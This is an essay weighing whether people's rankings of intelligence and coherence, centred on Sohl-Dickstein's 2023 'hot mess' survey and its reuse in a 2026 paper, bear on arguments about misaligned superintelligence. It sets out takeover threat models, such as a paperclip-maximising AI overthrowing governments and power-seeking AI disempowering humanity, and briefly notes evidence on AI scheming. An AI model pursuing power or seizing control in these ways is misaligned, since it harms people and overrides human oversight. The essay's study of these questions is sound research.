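# How much should lay judgments of intelligence and agency count in AI risk arguments?

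## The place of intelligence and goal pursuit in arguments about AI risk

In AI safety research, misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its builders or users want. Many researchers worry that a misaligned system far more intelligent than any human could do permanent damage, up to human extinction. Part of that worry rests on the general claim that more capable systems pursue their goals more consistently. There is no agreed way to test this claim, so some critics have asked people questions such as whether a company is more intelligent than an ant, and which of the two behaves more as if it had a single set of goals. Answers based on ordinary concepts rather than measurement are lay judgments, even when a neuroscientist ranks ants against companies by "coherence". Whether these judgments should change anyone's estimate of the danger depends first on what intelligence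 and goal pursuit contribute to the argument.

### The misalignment argument

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who doubts the conclusion, sketched the usual argument in 2023 in roughly these steps:

1. AI developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by the developers or by the machines themselves, will produce superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any human or human institution.
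3. A superintelligent machine will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal it has. (The assumption of consistent goal pursuit enters here.)
4. If that goal differs even slightly from what humans value, the outcome will be disastrous, because taking power away from humans is a useful step in a great many plans.

The claim about effectiveness is both that a superintelligent machine will be able to achieve a great deal and that it will keep directing all of that ability at one goal. Sohl-Dickstein calls this consistency "supercoherence", defined as behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or human institution. In the stock example, a company tells an AI to maximise paperclip production, and the AI overthrows governments to make room for factories. It can do this only if it wants paperclips, and nothing that conflicts with them, throughout a long campaign.

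More careful versions of the argument make the same assumption in other places. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful, agentic AI; (2) there will be strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale until all of humanity is disempowered; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe. The word "agentic" in premise 1 already implies consistent goal pursuit, and premise 4 also depends on it.

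Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that defenders of the argument often merge: that power would help agents with many different goals, and that such agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, since Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad adds that many arguments from the first claim to the second treat AI systems as optimisers of goals, and that it may not be obvious that they are.

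Some people who take the danger seriously also doubt the assumption. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, lists the idea that AI models fix on a single narrow goal among the "hidden assumptions" of the pessimistic case. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much messier, with a wide range of humanlike motivations picked up from human text. Yet he also writes that long-term coherence rises with capability, because longer tasks demand it. Both claims can be true only if staying on course through a long task is different from having one permanent goal, though the word "coherence" is used for both. Some arguments for AI risk need neither, but the four-step argument needs something close to a single permanent goal.

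### Capability, goal-directedness, coherence and perceived agency

Everyday words like "smart" and "driven" blur together four attributes, including capability and goal-directedness. Capability is how well a system can perform tasks or bring about outcomes; surveys usually call it "intelligence". Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its capabilities in pursuit of a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), the source of this definition, compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities in full. On this measure, a clumsy builder who builds as well as their abilities allow scores as fully goal-directed.

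Coherence is the degree to which behaviour fits one consistent set of goals. Perceived agency, by contrast, is a rating of how capable people think something is of planning, remembering, communicating and controlling itself. Psychologists use the term in studying mind perception, which is the attribution of mental capacities to people, animals, machines or groups.

A thermostat has almost no capability, but all of it goes into holding a temperature, and it never works against itself. So it is goal-directed and coherent without being capable, and few people would say it has self-control.

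A gifted but erratic person is the reverse case. Suppose she puts all her talent into founding a company in March and into dismantling it in June. She is highly capable, and anyone would credit her with a mind. She is also highly goal-directed in any given month, but her goals lack coherence across the year.

A chess program can play better than any human, and it pursues checkmate coherently. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) places it above a thermostat on a scale of agency because it plans many moves ahead. People may still rate its agency as low if they are asked whether it can communicate or restrain itself, because its play gives them much less evidence of those abilities.

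Putting intelligence and goal pursuit on a single scale causes problems. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), describes a spectrum that runs from a simple thermostat, through one that intelligently controls the windows, to a system that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. But the simple thermostat is already consistent about temperature. The systems further along differ mainly in capability, and therefore in the range of opportunities they can recognise and take. Grace allows that the spectrum may have more than one dimension, and survey answers should be judged on several.

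### What it means to fit a utility function

The most exact version of coherence comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Behaviour fits the function if the agent always takes the available option whose outcome has the highest number.

For a finite list of sure outcomes, such numbers exist when preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

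Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, illustrates the point with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and onion to mushroom can score onion 3, pineapple 2 and mushroom 1. If they instead prefer mushroom to onion, no scores can match their preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

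Most real choices are gambles, and a maximiser of expected utility values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a coin, giving you one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so a maximiser of expected utility accepts the offer.

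John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles can be represented in this way if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble containing X to the same gamble with Y in its place. Continuity rules out any outcome so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it would outweigh every other outcome.

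### Why capable agents might come to fit one

None of this yet gives a reason to expect a capable machine to have such preferences. The usual argument is that agents without them lose things they want. Suppose the pizza lover with the circular preferences is about to receive a mushroom slice. She pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion, and for free again back to mushroom. She ends up with the same slice and a penny less. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated because another strategy (here, keeping the slice) would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

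The argument is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if nobody can represent it as maximising expected utility, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue such strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced agents will look like maximisers of expected utility.

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful machine's remaining lapses would be too subtle for humans to spot, so it would still look coherent to us. Sohl-Dickstein considers nearly the opposite possibility, that people who can't follow a clever creature's plans may mistake its well-motivated actions for incoherence. If both effects are real, we can infer rather little about how coherent a very capable system is from how coherent it looks to humans.

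In *There are no coherence theorems*, a post from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, EJT objects that the theorems people cite do not establish the argument's starting point. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, contains nothing about dominated strategies. The weak assumption is completeness, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to when someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a gap rather than indifference, because the dollar would tip an indifferent agent towards the egg. An agent with such gaps cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

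The agent might trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar down. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can refuse to choose anything it ranks strictly below an option it has already turned down. EJT shows that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, this policy protects it from every such loss without requiring it to act against a preference. Someone with the circular pizza preferences who takes each swap as it comes still loses the penny. But the step from "won't throw things away" to "has one complete utility function" fails.

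### The objection that almost any behaviour fits

A different objection, made by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in 2018, is that the conclusion has no content even if it is true. In his example, a creature lies twitching on the ground. If utility is 1 for whatever the creature does in each exact situation, where a situation is the whole history of the world so far, and 0 for anything else, then the creature maximises utility perfectly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility trivially describes any behaviour once it applies to whole histories, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the point to an "agent" that does nothing. Since twitching is harmless, the fact that something maximises some utility function is not by itself a reason to fear it.

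Coherence becomes testable once someone specifies what counts as an outcome. Economists do this with shopping baskets and prices. By Afriat's theorem, choices from a set of budgets fit utility maximisation if and only if they pass a consistency test called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A shopper fails this test by buying basket A when B is affordable and, at other prices, buying B when A is strictly cheaper. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the theorem in training AI models. There is no such standard list of outcomes for ants or companies, so anyone who calls an ant coherent has already decided, perhaps without noticing, what its options and outcomes are.

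Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's objection proves less than people take it to. Coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely, even if it makes none impossible. Whether a creature is coherent also depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there, and the other is deadlocked over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the deadlocked couple has a reason to change, and sooner or later their car will probably move.

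Grace also describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Unusual preferences might explain these choices. But if its only goals are a good membership and saving money, the program and its makers have a reason to revise how it weighs them. Competition from less wasteful systems would also encourage such revisions. Grace guesses that they mostly make a system more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, since a system that stops undoing its own work changes the world more.

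The strength of these forces is unknown. Grace points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that a system without anything like preferences might not be subject to these forces at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds, drawing on the philosopher Adam Bales, that maximising expected utility can have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits. The theory therefore supports a tendency toward coherence in systems that have preferences and some means of revising them, but it does not specify how quickly they become more coherent or how capable they must be before the tendency prevails.

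### Grace's wider counterarguments

Grace's 2022 list breaks the basic case for existential risk from AI into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and a future containing such systems will then probably be bad. Grace observes that forces of uncertain strength push toward goal-directedness and that nobody knows how much of it a disaster requires, and this uncertainty is central to the list.

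It isn't clear that everyone means the same thing by "goal-directed". The kind of goal-directedness that employers would pay for may not imply a drive to control everything. Exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. Grace calls systems that push toward goals without being maximisers "pseudo-agents". A household robot that ran only on reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North") could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to tidy or trying to make itself more consistent. Buyers might prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

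Self-correction can also go wrong. Grace imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks repairs like this are probably rarer than ones that help, but that is a judgment about likelihood, and the argument was supposed to rest on a theorem.

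Grace disputes the claim about bad goals, arguing that AI values might be close enough to human ones, or might concern only the near future. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no reason to accumulate resources for later games.

The remaining objections question how much power intelligence brings. Humans are powerful largely because they share and store what they discover; a genius in the Stone Age could struggle all day for a pot of water. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. These comparisons are loose, and a machine that can copy itself and has read most of the internet is not much like a Stone Age genius. But they do show that raters could rank intelligence correctly and still not have ranked power.

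### Why ask people at all

It is hard to test whether coherence rises with capability because, as Sohl-Dickstein says, neither "intelligent" nor "coherent" has an accepted, objective measure. Everitt and colleagues found that earlier AI research often equated goal-directedness with success at a task, which confuses it with capability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls the current evidence on scheming by AI systems limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret. Even one of Shah's critics, in the LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, describes goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that *seems* aimed at something.

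Sohl-Dickstein accepted the vagueness, because the misalignment argument relies on the same fuzzy words and it seemed fair to find out how people apply them. In a 2023 survey, Sohl-Dickstein had scientists rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models to test what has become known as the hot mess hypothesis, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

How much such a ranking should count as evidence for a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the ranking if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of ten multiplies the prior odds on the claim by ten. If raters would have produced the same ranking whatever the machines were like, the ratio is one and the odds do not change.

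## The 2023 survey that ranked 60 entities by intelligence and coherence

Whichever view of machines is correct, the likelihood of a given ranking depends on who made it and what they thought they were ranking. Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists for the survey, all of whom knew him personally. Each had a PhD or was working towards one, and had done research in machine learning, neuroscience or, most often, both. He hoped these volunteers would take care over the task and judge AI models and animals better than most people could. He still called the result a pilot and described it as "suggestive rather than definitive".

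### Choosing the entities

Four of the scientists wrote the list of 60 entities. One named well-known machine learning models of varied capability, another non-human organisms, another famous people of varied intelligence, and another human institutions such as companies and governments. Sohl-Dickstein published the results in a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He promised not to publish the names of the people on the list, though he revealed that Elon Musk was among them. Commenters on the forum LessWrong mention some of the other entries, including an ant, a sloth, the US Congress, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and image models that range from CLIP down to a simple linear classifier.

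The list of people runs from about median intelligence upwards because the scientist who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone with a reputation for stupidity.

That list also included fictional characters, whom Sohl-Dickstein left out of the published results. Before any sorting began, he had told the person who wrote the list that he would analyse them separately, because invented people may not combine traits the way real people do. Their rankings were too noisy to interpret, since a rater can treat Sherlock Holmes as either a brilliant detective or words on a page. Some raters put the characters among real people, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence or grouped them with organisations.

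### Ranking them

Five scientists sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The survey had 15 roles in all but only 14 participants, because the scientist who listed the organisms also sorted the entities by intelligence.

In the covering message, raters were asked to arrange the list from low to high without overthinking it, and were warned that they would have to compare things that cannot really be compared. Their answers are therefore first impressions from well-informed people.

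Sohl-Dickstein took several steps to keep his own views and his raters' from shaping the outcome. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis. He used his colleagues' lists of entities unchanged, so he could not pick ones that suited him, and he shuffled the starting order for each rater. No rater ranked the entities on both intelligence and coherence, so none could make a second ranking fit a theory about the first. But the two groups could still have shared a stereotype, such as that simple creatures are single-minded and clever ones are conflicted.

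### The two questions

The intelligence question was "How intelligent is this entity?" A note added that it concerned capability and was "explicitly not about competence". Raters were to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used its intelligence.

Under this instruction, raters judge capability separately from goal-directedness, which a test of the hypothesis requires. If they had counted success at reaching goals as intelligence, single-minded entities would have scored higher on intelligence, making the two rankings more similar. The instruction is hard to follow, though, because nobody observes the intelligence that a company fails to use.

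The coherence question came in three phrasings:

- how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise "a single fixed utility function";
- how well its behaviour matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals";
- how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

For machine learning models, raters were asked to consider the tasks people use a model for and to disregard its training. Training adjusts a model to score well on a chosen measure, so a rater who considered training might have called every model coherent. Sohl-Dickstein points out that this measure often has little to do with how people later use the model.

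He gave three phrasings to reduce ambiguity, but they may have increased it. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of later work on the same hypothesis, argues that the phrasings about utility and consistent goals bring to mind something that wants one fairly specific thing. The "hot mess" phrasing is about whether an entity's parts work against each other. The commenter's example of such conflict is a person who keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it. A woman who successfully manages a job, three children and a choir has many goals but hardly ever undermines herself. Raters could put her near the bottom or the top for coherence, depending on which phrasing they followed.

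Shah's objection that almost any behaviour fits some utility function also applies to the utility phrasing. Raters were not told which outcomes count for an ant or for Congress, so each had to decide this alone for all 60 entities. The phrase "hot mess" probably biased the ratings as well, since people normally use it about other people and it takes some effort to apply it to an oak tree.

### The results by category

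Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's position across the five intelligence rankings and across the six coherence rankings, then plotted one average against the other. He made separate plots for living creatures, human organisations and machine learning models. In all three, the entities that one group of raters considered more intelligent were generally the ones that the other group considered less coherent. Among the commenters' examples, an ant ranked as more coherent than AlphaGo, and Congress ranked near the bottom.

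The post plots these relationships but gives no correlation coefficients in its text. Sohl-Dickstein released the anonymised rankings and his analysis code.

The plot for living creatures combines people with other organisms. Sohl-Dickstein writes that the trend also holds among humans, but he doesn't plot humans alone. Since the list contains nobody much below median intelligence, the downward slope for living creatures could come largely from the gap between people and everything else. The slope would then reflect how scientists see humanity compared with sloths and ants, and would be little evidence about whether clever people are less coherent than average ones, which he calls unclear.

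When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the entities together, coherence still fell as intelligence rose within each category, but each category followed its own line. At the same rated intelligence, machine learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution might explain this, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if its members use it to survive and reproduce. A similar pressure might act on institutions, and he proposes checking whether long-lived ones seem more coherent than others of equal intelligence.

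He also considers whether companies might really be smarter or more coherent than individual people, perhaps because internal rules direct many employees towards one goal. If so, he writes, AI developers might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make single models more powerful.

That puts a lot of weight on comparisons between a company and a person, which he warns are less reliable than comparisons within a category. At least one rater told him they had ranked every organisation above every individual human, because organisations are made of humans and they could think of no other way to compare the two. There were only five intelligence raters, so this rater's rule determined a fifth of every organisation's score.

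Something similar may have happened with the machines. One reader of the published rankings reported that only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, above an oak tree. GPT-3 could already write passable essays, so some raters may have been reluctant to call any software intelligent. This would help explain why machines looked so incoherent for their intelligence. If raters ranked the models too low, they appear on the plot beside plants and simple animals, which scored high on coherence. Ranking the models by their capabilities would put them beside cleverer animals, which scored lower on coherence, and the gap would shrink.

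### Agreement between raters

Sohl-Dickstein measured agreement among the raters by calculating rank correlations between their lists. A rank correlation is 1 when two people produce the same order, −1 when they produce opposite orders, and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The five intelligence raters form ten pairs, and the six coherence raters form fifteen.

The intelligence rankings were fairly similar, even for entities from different categories. The coherence rankings, in his words, "differ wildly".

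He judged that the downward slopes held up despite this disagreement, because the error bars on the averages were smaller than the effect. To illustrate what such an error bar measures with invented numbers, suppose six raters give the ant coherence positions of 55, 50, 58, 20, 52 and 47, where 60 is the most coherent. The average is 47. The standard error is the standard deviation of the positions (about 13.8) divided by the square root of the number of raters, which gives about 5.6. Another six raters from the same pool would probably produce an average not far from 47, even though one of the first six said 20.

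But using the error bar assumes that the 20 is noise around a shared answer. The dissenter may have been answering a different question, having imagined an ant following a misplaced scent trail in circles while the others imagined one carrying food home. The average would then mix two attributes, even if the standard error were small. Sohl-Dickstein drew much the same lesson, that the disagreement should make readers "suspicious of exactly what we are measuring".

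### Sohl-Dickstein's caveats

He lists three ways his conclusion could mislead. One is that the trend might break down at some level of intelligence. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. He therefore proposes monitoring whether intelligence and coherence start to rise together in AI systems. If they do, he says, developers should worry more about the single-minded kind of misalignment.

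Raters may also have meant something different by "coherent" than people do when they argue about superintelligence. A crow might look less coherent than a sea anemone because people cannot follow the crow's plans, even if it is no less coherent.

The remaining caveat is that even if the raters are right about both intelligence and coherence, a smarter but less coherent entity could still get more of what it wants. He treats effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. In made-up units, an entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30.

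His wording is not always as careful as these caveats. In his plot captions he reports what people "judged", but in his closing section he describes the experiment as evidence that behaviour becomes more incoherent as entities become smarter, and infers that people should worry less about existential risk from errors in value alignment. A LessWrong commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that the survey had found an inverse correlation only between people's ratings of intelligence and coherence. Because the survey collected only ratings, it cannot show whether intelligence and coherence themselves are inversely correlated.

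### A better version of the survey

Sohl-Dickstein said he would improve the study by recruiting more raters from more varied backgrounds, including a wider range of entities, and registering hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. He also suggested asking about other attributes, such as trustworthiness, benevolence and how much damage an entity can do. The question about damage would have been especially useful, because the argument about AI risk is ultimately about damage.

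He would also replace the sorting task with paired comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Sorting 60 items is tedious, and an entity's position depends on what else is on the list. Adding twenty insects, for example, may widen the gap in rank between an ant and an ostrich. Paired comparisons can yield Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. The difference between two scores corresponds to the share of comparisons that the higher-scoring entity should win. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Sixty entities form 1,770 pairs, but each rater could answer as few as they liked and stick to the entities they know about.

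The most informative change to the survey would be to the definition of coherence. Sohl-Dickstein recommends making it more precise and also deliberately varying it between raters. Recruiting more people would shrink the error bars but leave the definition ambiguous. If separate groups used the "single utility function" and "self-undermining" versions, and intelligence correlated negatively with both, the result would be much harder to attribute to one odd phrase. If only one correlation were negative, we would at least know which idea the original raters had been expressing.

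He thinks it would be better still to replace the ratings with objective measures. Computing power used in training could stand in for the intelligence of AI models, IQ for that of people, and brain size relative to body size for that of animals. Coherence is harder to measure, but he suggests testing whether a model's performance holds up under small changes to a task, or estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as food or staff time, an animal or organisation uses on things unrelated to its survival or mission.

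Nobody appears to have published a replication of the survey, with or without these changes.

### The survey's reuse in 2026

The original rankings did reappear, however, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored. The paper tested the hypothesis directly on AI models by measuring error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

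The paper's central figure on model size has three panels under the heading "Larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent". One panel shows language models of different sizes answering exam questions, another shows small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, and the middle one shows the 2023 survey.

To make the survey match, Hägele and colleagues inverted the coherence ranks and called the result "error-incoherence". This is harmless because it only reverses the order of the 60 entities, so a downward slope becomes an upward slope of the same steepness.

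The new name does not fit, because calculating error-incoherence requires repeated attempts at the same task and a correct answer to compare them with. The 2023 raters had neither. Hägele and colleagues write that a consistent error can be defined only relative to a target, yet they list the survey among tasks that they say all have well-defined targets.

An entity can also be incoherent by one measure and perfectly coherent by the other. Suppose a company's sales department promises customers a delivery date each month, and its warehouse always misses that date by a week, for the same reason. Raters could fairly call this self-undermining and rank the company low on coherence, but its error-incoherence would be zero because it fails in exactly the same way each time.

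The move also introduced smaller errors. The paper reports 15 subjects, which counts the scientist with two roles twice. The figure caption refers to people's rankings of "incoherence", but they were asked about coherence.

In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Hägele and colleagues describe the raters as experts who judged more intelligent AI systems to be less coherent. The raters were experts in machine learning and neuroscience, but it is less clear that anyone is an expert in how consistently an image classifier pursues goals. One LessWrong commenter had remarked in 2023 that nobody surveyed was qualified to say what the image classifier ResNet-18 wants.

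The survey's placement affected how its author counted the evidence. Critics complained that most of the 2026 experiments did not show larger models becoming more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this was hard to judge, and that "two out of three experimental settings" in the figure showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. One of those two was the survey. Without it, the figure contains one experiment with a positive relationship, which used small models on an artificial task, and one with mixed results.

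*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls it "unserious" to use the survey as a separate line of evidence. Its larger complaint is that the "Hot Mess" paper called its technical measure simply "incoherence", which invited readers to think of the everyday sense of the word. One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the term had caused confusion, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team then revised the paper, which now uses "error-incoherence" in most places.

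This was a clear improvement for the model experiments, but it made matters worse for the survey, because the raters had been thinking of something at least close to "incoherence" in the everyday sense.

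## The case for counting such judgments as evidence

The everyday sense of "incoherence" is a drawback for researchers who want to match a technical measure, but it is useful for checking the argument about misaligned superintelligence, because people make that argument in everyday words too. Someone who warns that a clever machine will pursue its goal relentlessly means roughly what their readers would mean, not something about the share of the machine's error that comes from variance. If competent speakers keep calling things intelligent but declining to call them coherent, that counts against the claim that intelligence brings coherence, in its ordinary sense. Defenders of the claim can answer that they meant a technical property, but then they have to define it and show that capable systems have it.

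### What shared judgments can settle

The philosopher Frank Jackson gives the best-known defence of consulting ordinary judgments in this way. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he argues that anyone investigating whether people have free will, for example, must first know what would count as free will, and that the way people sort cases is the guide to this. He compares the investigator to a bounty hunter, who needs the description on the wanted poster to find the person. Jackson favours opinion polls when it is unclear whether other people share a philosopher's reactions. A ranking of 60 entities is a poll of this kind, though an unusually demanding one.

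Ordinary speakers can be wrong about what their own words apply to, as English speakers were when they called whales fish. A defender of Jackson can reply that speakers stopped when they learned more about whales, and that their readiness to stop was already part of what they meant by "fish". On this view, a concept depends on what people would say about a case once they knew the relevant facts. The raters in 2023 got only a name and had to supply the facts from memory. When they ranked the US Congress low on coherence, they combined an understanding of the word with a belief about how Congress behaves, and Jackson's argument supports treating only the understanding as authoritative.

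Jackson makes much the same distinction himself. He defends a "modest" role for conceptual analysis, in which we use it to judge whether behaviour counts as coherent once we have a description of that behaviour, but not the "immodest" role of working out from our concepts what the world is like. Shared usage can therefore establish that a genius who keeps sabotaging her own projects is not coherent. To establish that geniuses tend to do this, the raters also have to know something about the things they are ranking.

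### A weak test of an untested argument

Sohl-Dickstein ran the survey less for conceptual reasons than because of his experience in his first field, computational neuroscience, in which he finished a PhD in 2012. He remembers the field as full of clever theories of the brain that contradicted one another and persisted because no available data could rule any of them out. He thinks writing about AI risk is in a similar state, with authors imagining that one part of a complex system, its intelligence, becomes infinite while the rest stays the same, and then reasoning in words about what would follow. His survey was small, but its results could have contradicted him.

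People who dislike the result of such a survey may also have to adjust their views. Suppose someone puts the chance that coherence rises with capability at 60%, and would have become more confident if the raters had ranked the cleverer entities as more coherent. To be consistent, they must become less confident when the raters don't. If the ranking Sohl-Dickstein got is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, their 60% should fall to 50%. They can consistently stay at 60% only if they would also have ignored a ranking that supported the claim.

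Neuroscience did have experiments, though. According to Sohl-Dickstein, they recorded from so few neurons that a determined reader could find an experiment to support any theory, so the data did not constrain anyone's theorizing. Eleven colleagues sorting a list will provide better evidence only if their judgments depend on how ants, companies and AI models actually behave.

### Predicting behaviour by attributing goals

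There is a general reason to think that people have some skill at this. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent. The third, the intentional stance, involves working out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants.

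In Dennett's example, a woman answers the phone, and we hear her tell her husband that he may bring his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew all the physics but nothing about beliefs would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction. Dennett also explains why we aren't justified in attributing beliefs and desires to everything. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is would not help us predict anything we couldn't predict already.

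This bears on coherence, because one version of the survey question was how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour. Anyone who has played against a chess program, owned a dog and worked for a company has spent years predicting behaviour from goals and finding out which predictions failed. If "it wants checkmate" is enough to predict the program, but predicting the company requires considering four departments with incompatible aims, that person has learned something about the program and the company as well as about the word "coherence".

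But a prediction can fail as easily because the predictor is ignorant as because the entity is inconsistent. Everyday predictions are also mostly short-range, while the four-step argument about superintelligence concerns behavior over a decade. The phone call lets us predict what the husband will do in the next hour, but he could keep that appointment while pursuing wildly inconsistent goals over the decade.

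The skill is less well established with AI systems. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) separates "deep" mental concepts, which are sensitive to how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend much less on it. If that is right, a user could correctly say what a chatbot wants without knowing how it was built. Shevlin also describes how developers now deliberately make chatbots humanlike, which gives users a reason to see a mind in them whether or not doing so helps predict their behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examined whether language models have stable dispositions to act, partly by the standards of interpretationism, which ties having beliefs and desires to being interpretable in terms of them. They found some favourable evidence, particularly from game-theoretic settings, but judged the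 data inconclusive overall.

### How accurately people judge human intelligence

Psychologists have checked judgments of intelligence against test scores for decades, usually by calculating the correlation between the two.

People can tell very little about intelligence from faces alone. For *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014) gave IQ tests to 80 biology students and showed their photographs to 85 raters. After adjustment for the attractiveness of the faces, the average rater's judgments correlated with IQ at only 0.06 for men and 0.02 for women. Pooling the ratings gave a stronger result for men, with IQ explaining about 19% of the variation that remained after accounting for age and attractiveness, but still no reliable result for women. *Blinded by Beauty* points out that even the result for men appeared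 only after the correction for attractiveness, which people don't make when they meet someone. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people rated 30 faces, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.13 with the targets' scores on a reasoning task, with individual raters ranging from −0.44 to 0.46.

Kleisner and colleagues also found that male and female raters agreed about the faces at 0.88, but nearly all of that agreement was about something other than intelligence. The fairly similar intelligence rankings from the 2023 raters are therefore weaker support than they seem.

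People judge intelligence much better when they can hear the person speak. Kleisner and colleagues review earlier work in which strangers' ratings correlated with test scores at 0.38 when they watched short films with sound, but showed no significant correlation when the films were silent. *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, which used 15 filmed episodes of each of 600 people, found that judged intelligence strongly predicted test results and that the way people read short sentences aloud was an especially good cue. Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, reports a German experiment in which 198 people watched 50 one-minute videos. The better judges relied on how clearly the speakers articulated and on what they said, and tended to be more intelligent themselves.

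Some researchers interpret this literature less favourably. *Intelligence is an illusion*, for which 161 students rated members of their group after five minutes together, calls first impressions of intelligence "probably wrong". There is also little reason to prefer snap judgments, which Sohl-Dickstein invited by telling raters not to overthink. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* analysed 21,739 judgments of people in short videos and found that intuition was no more accurate than deliberation.

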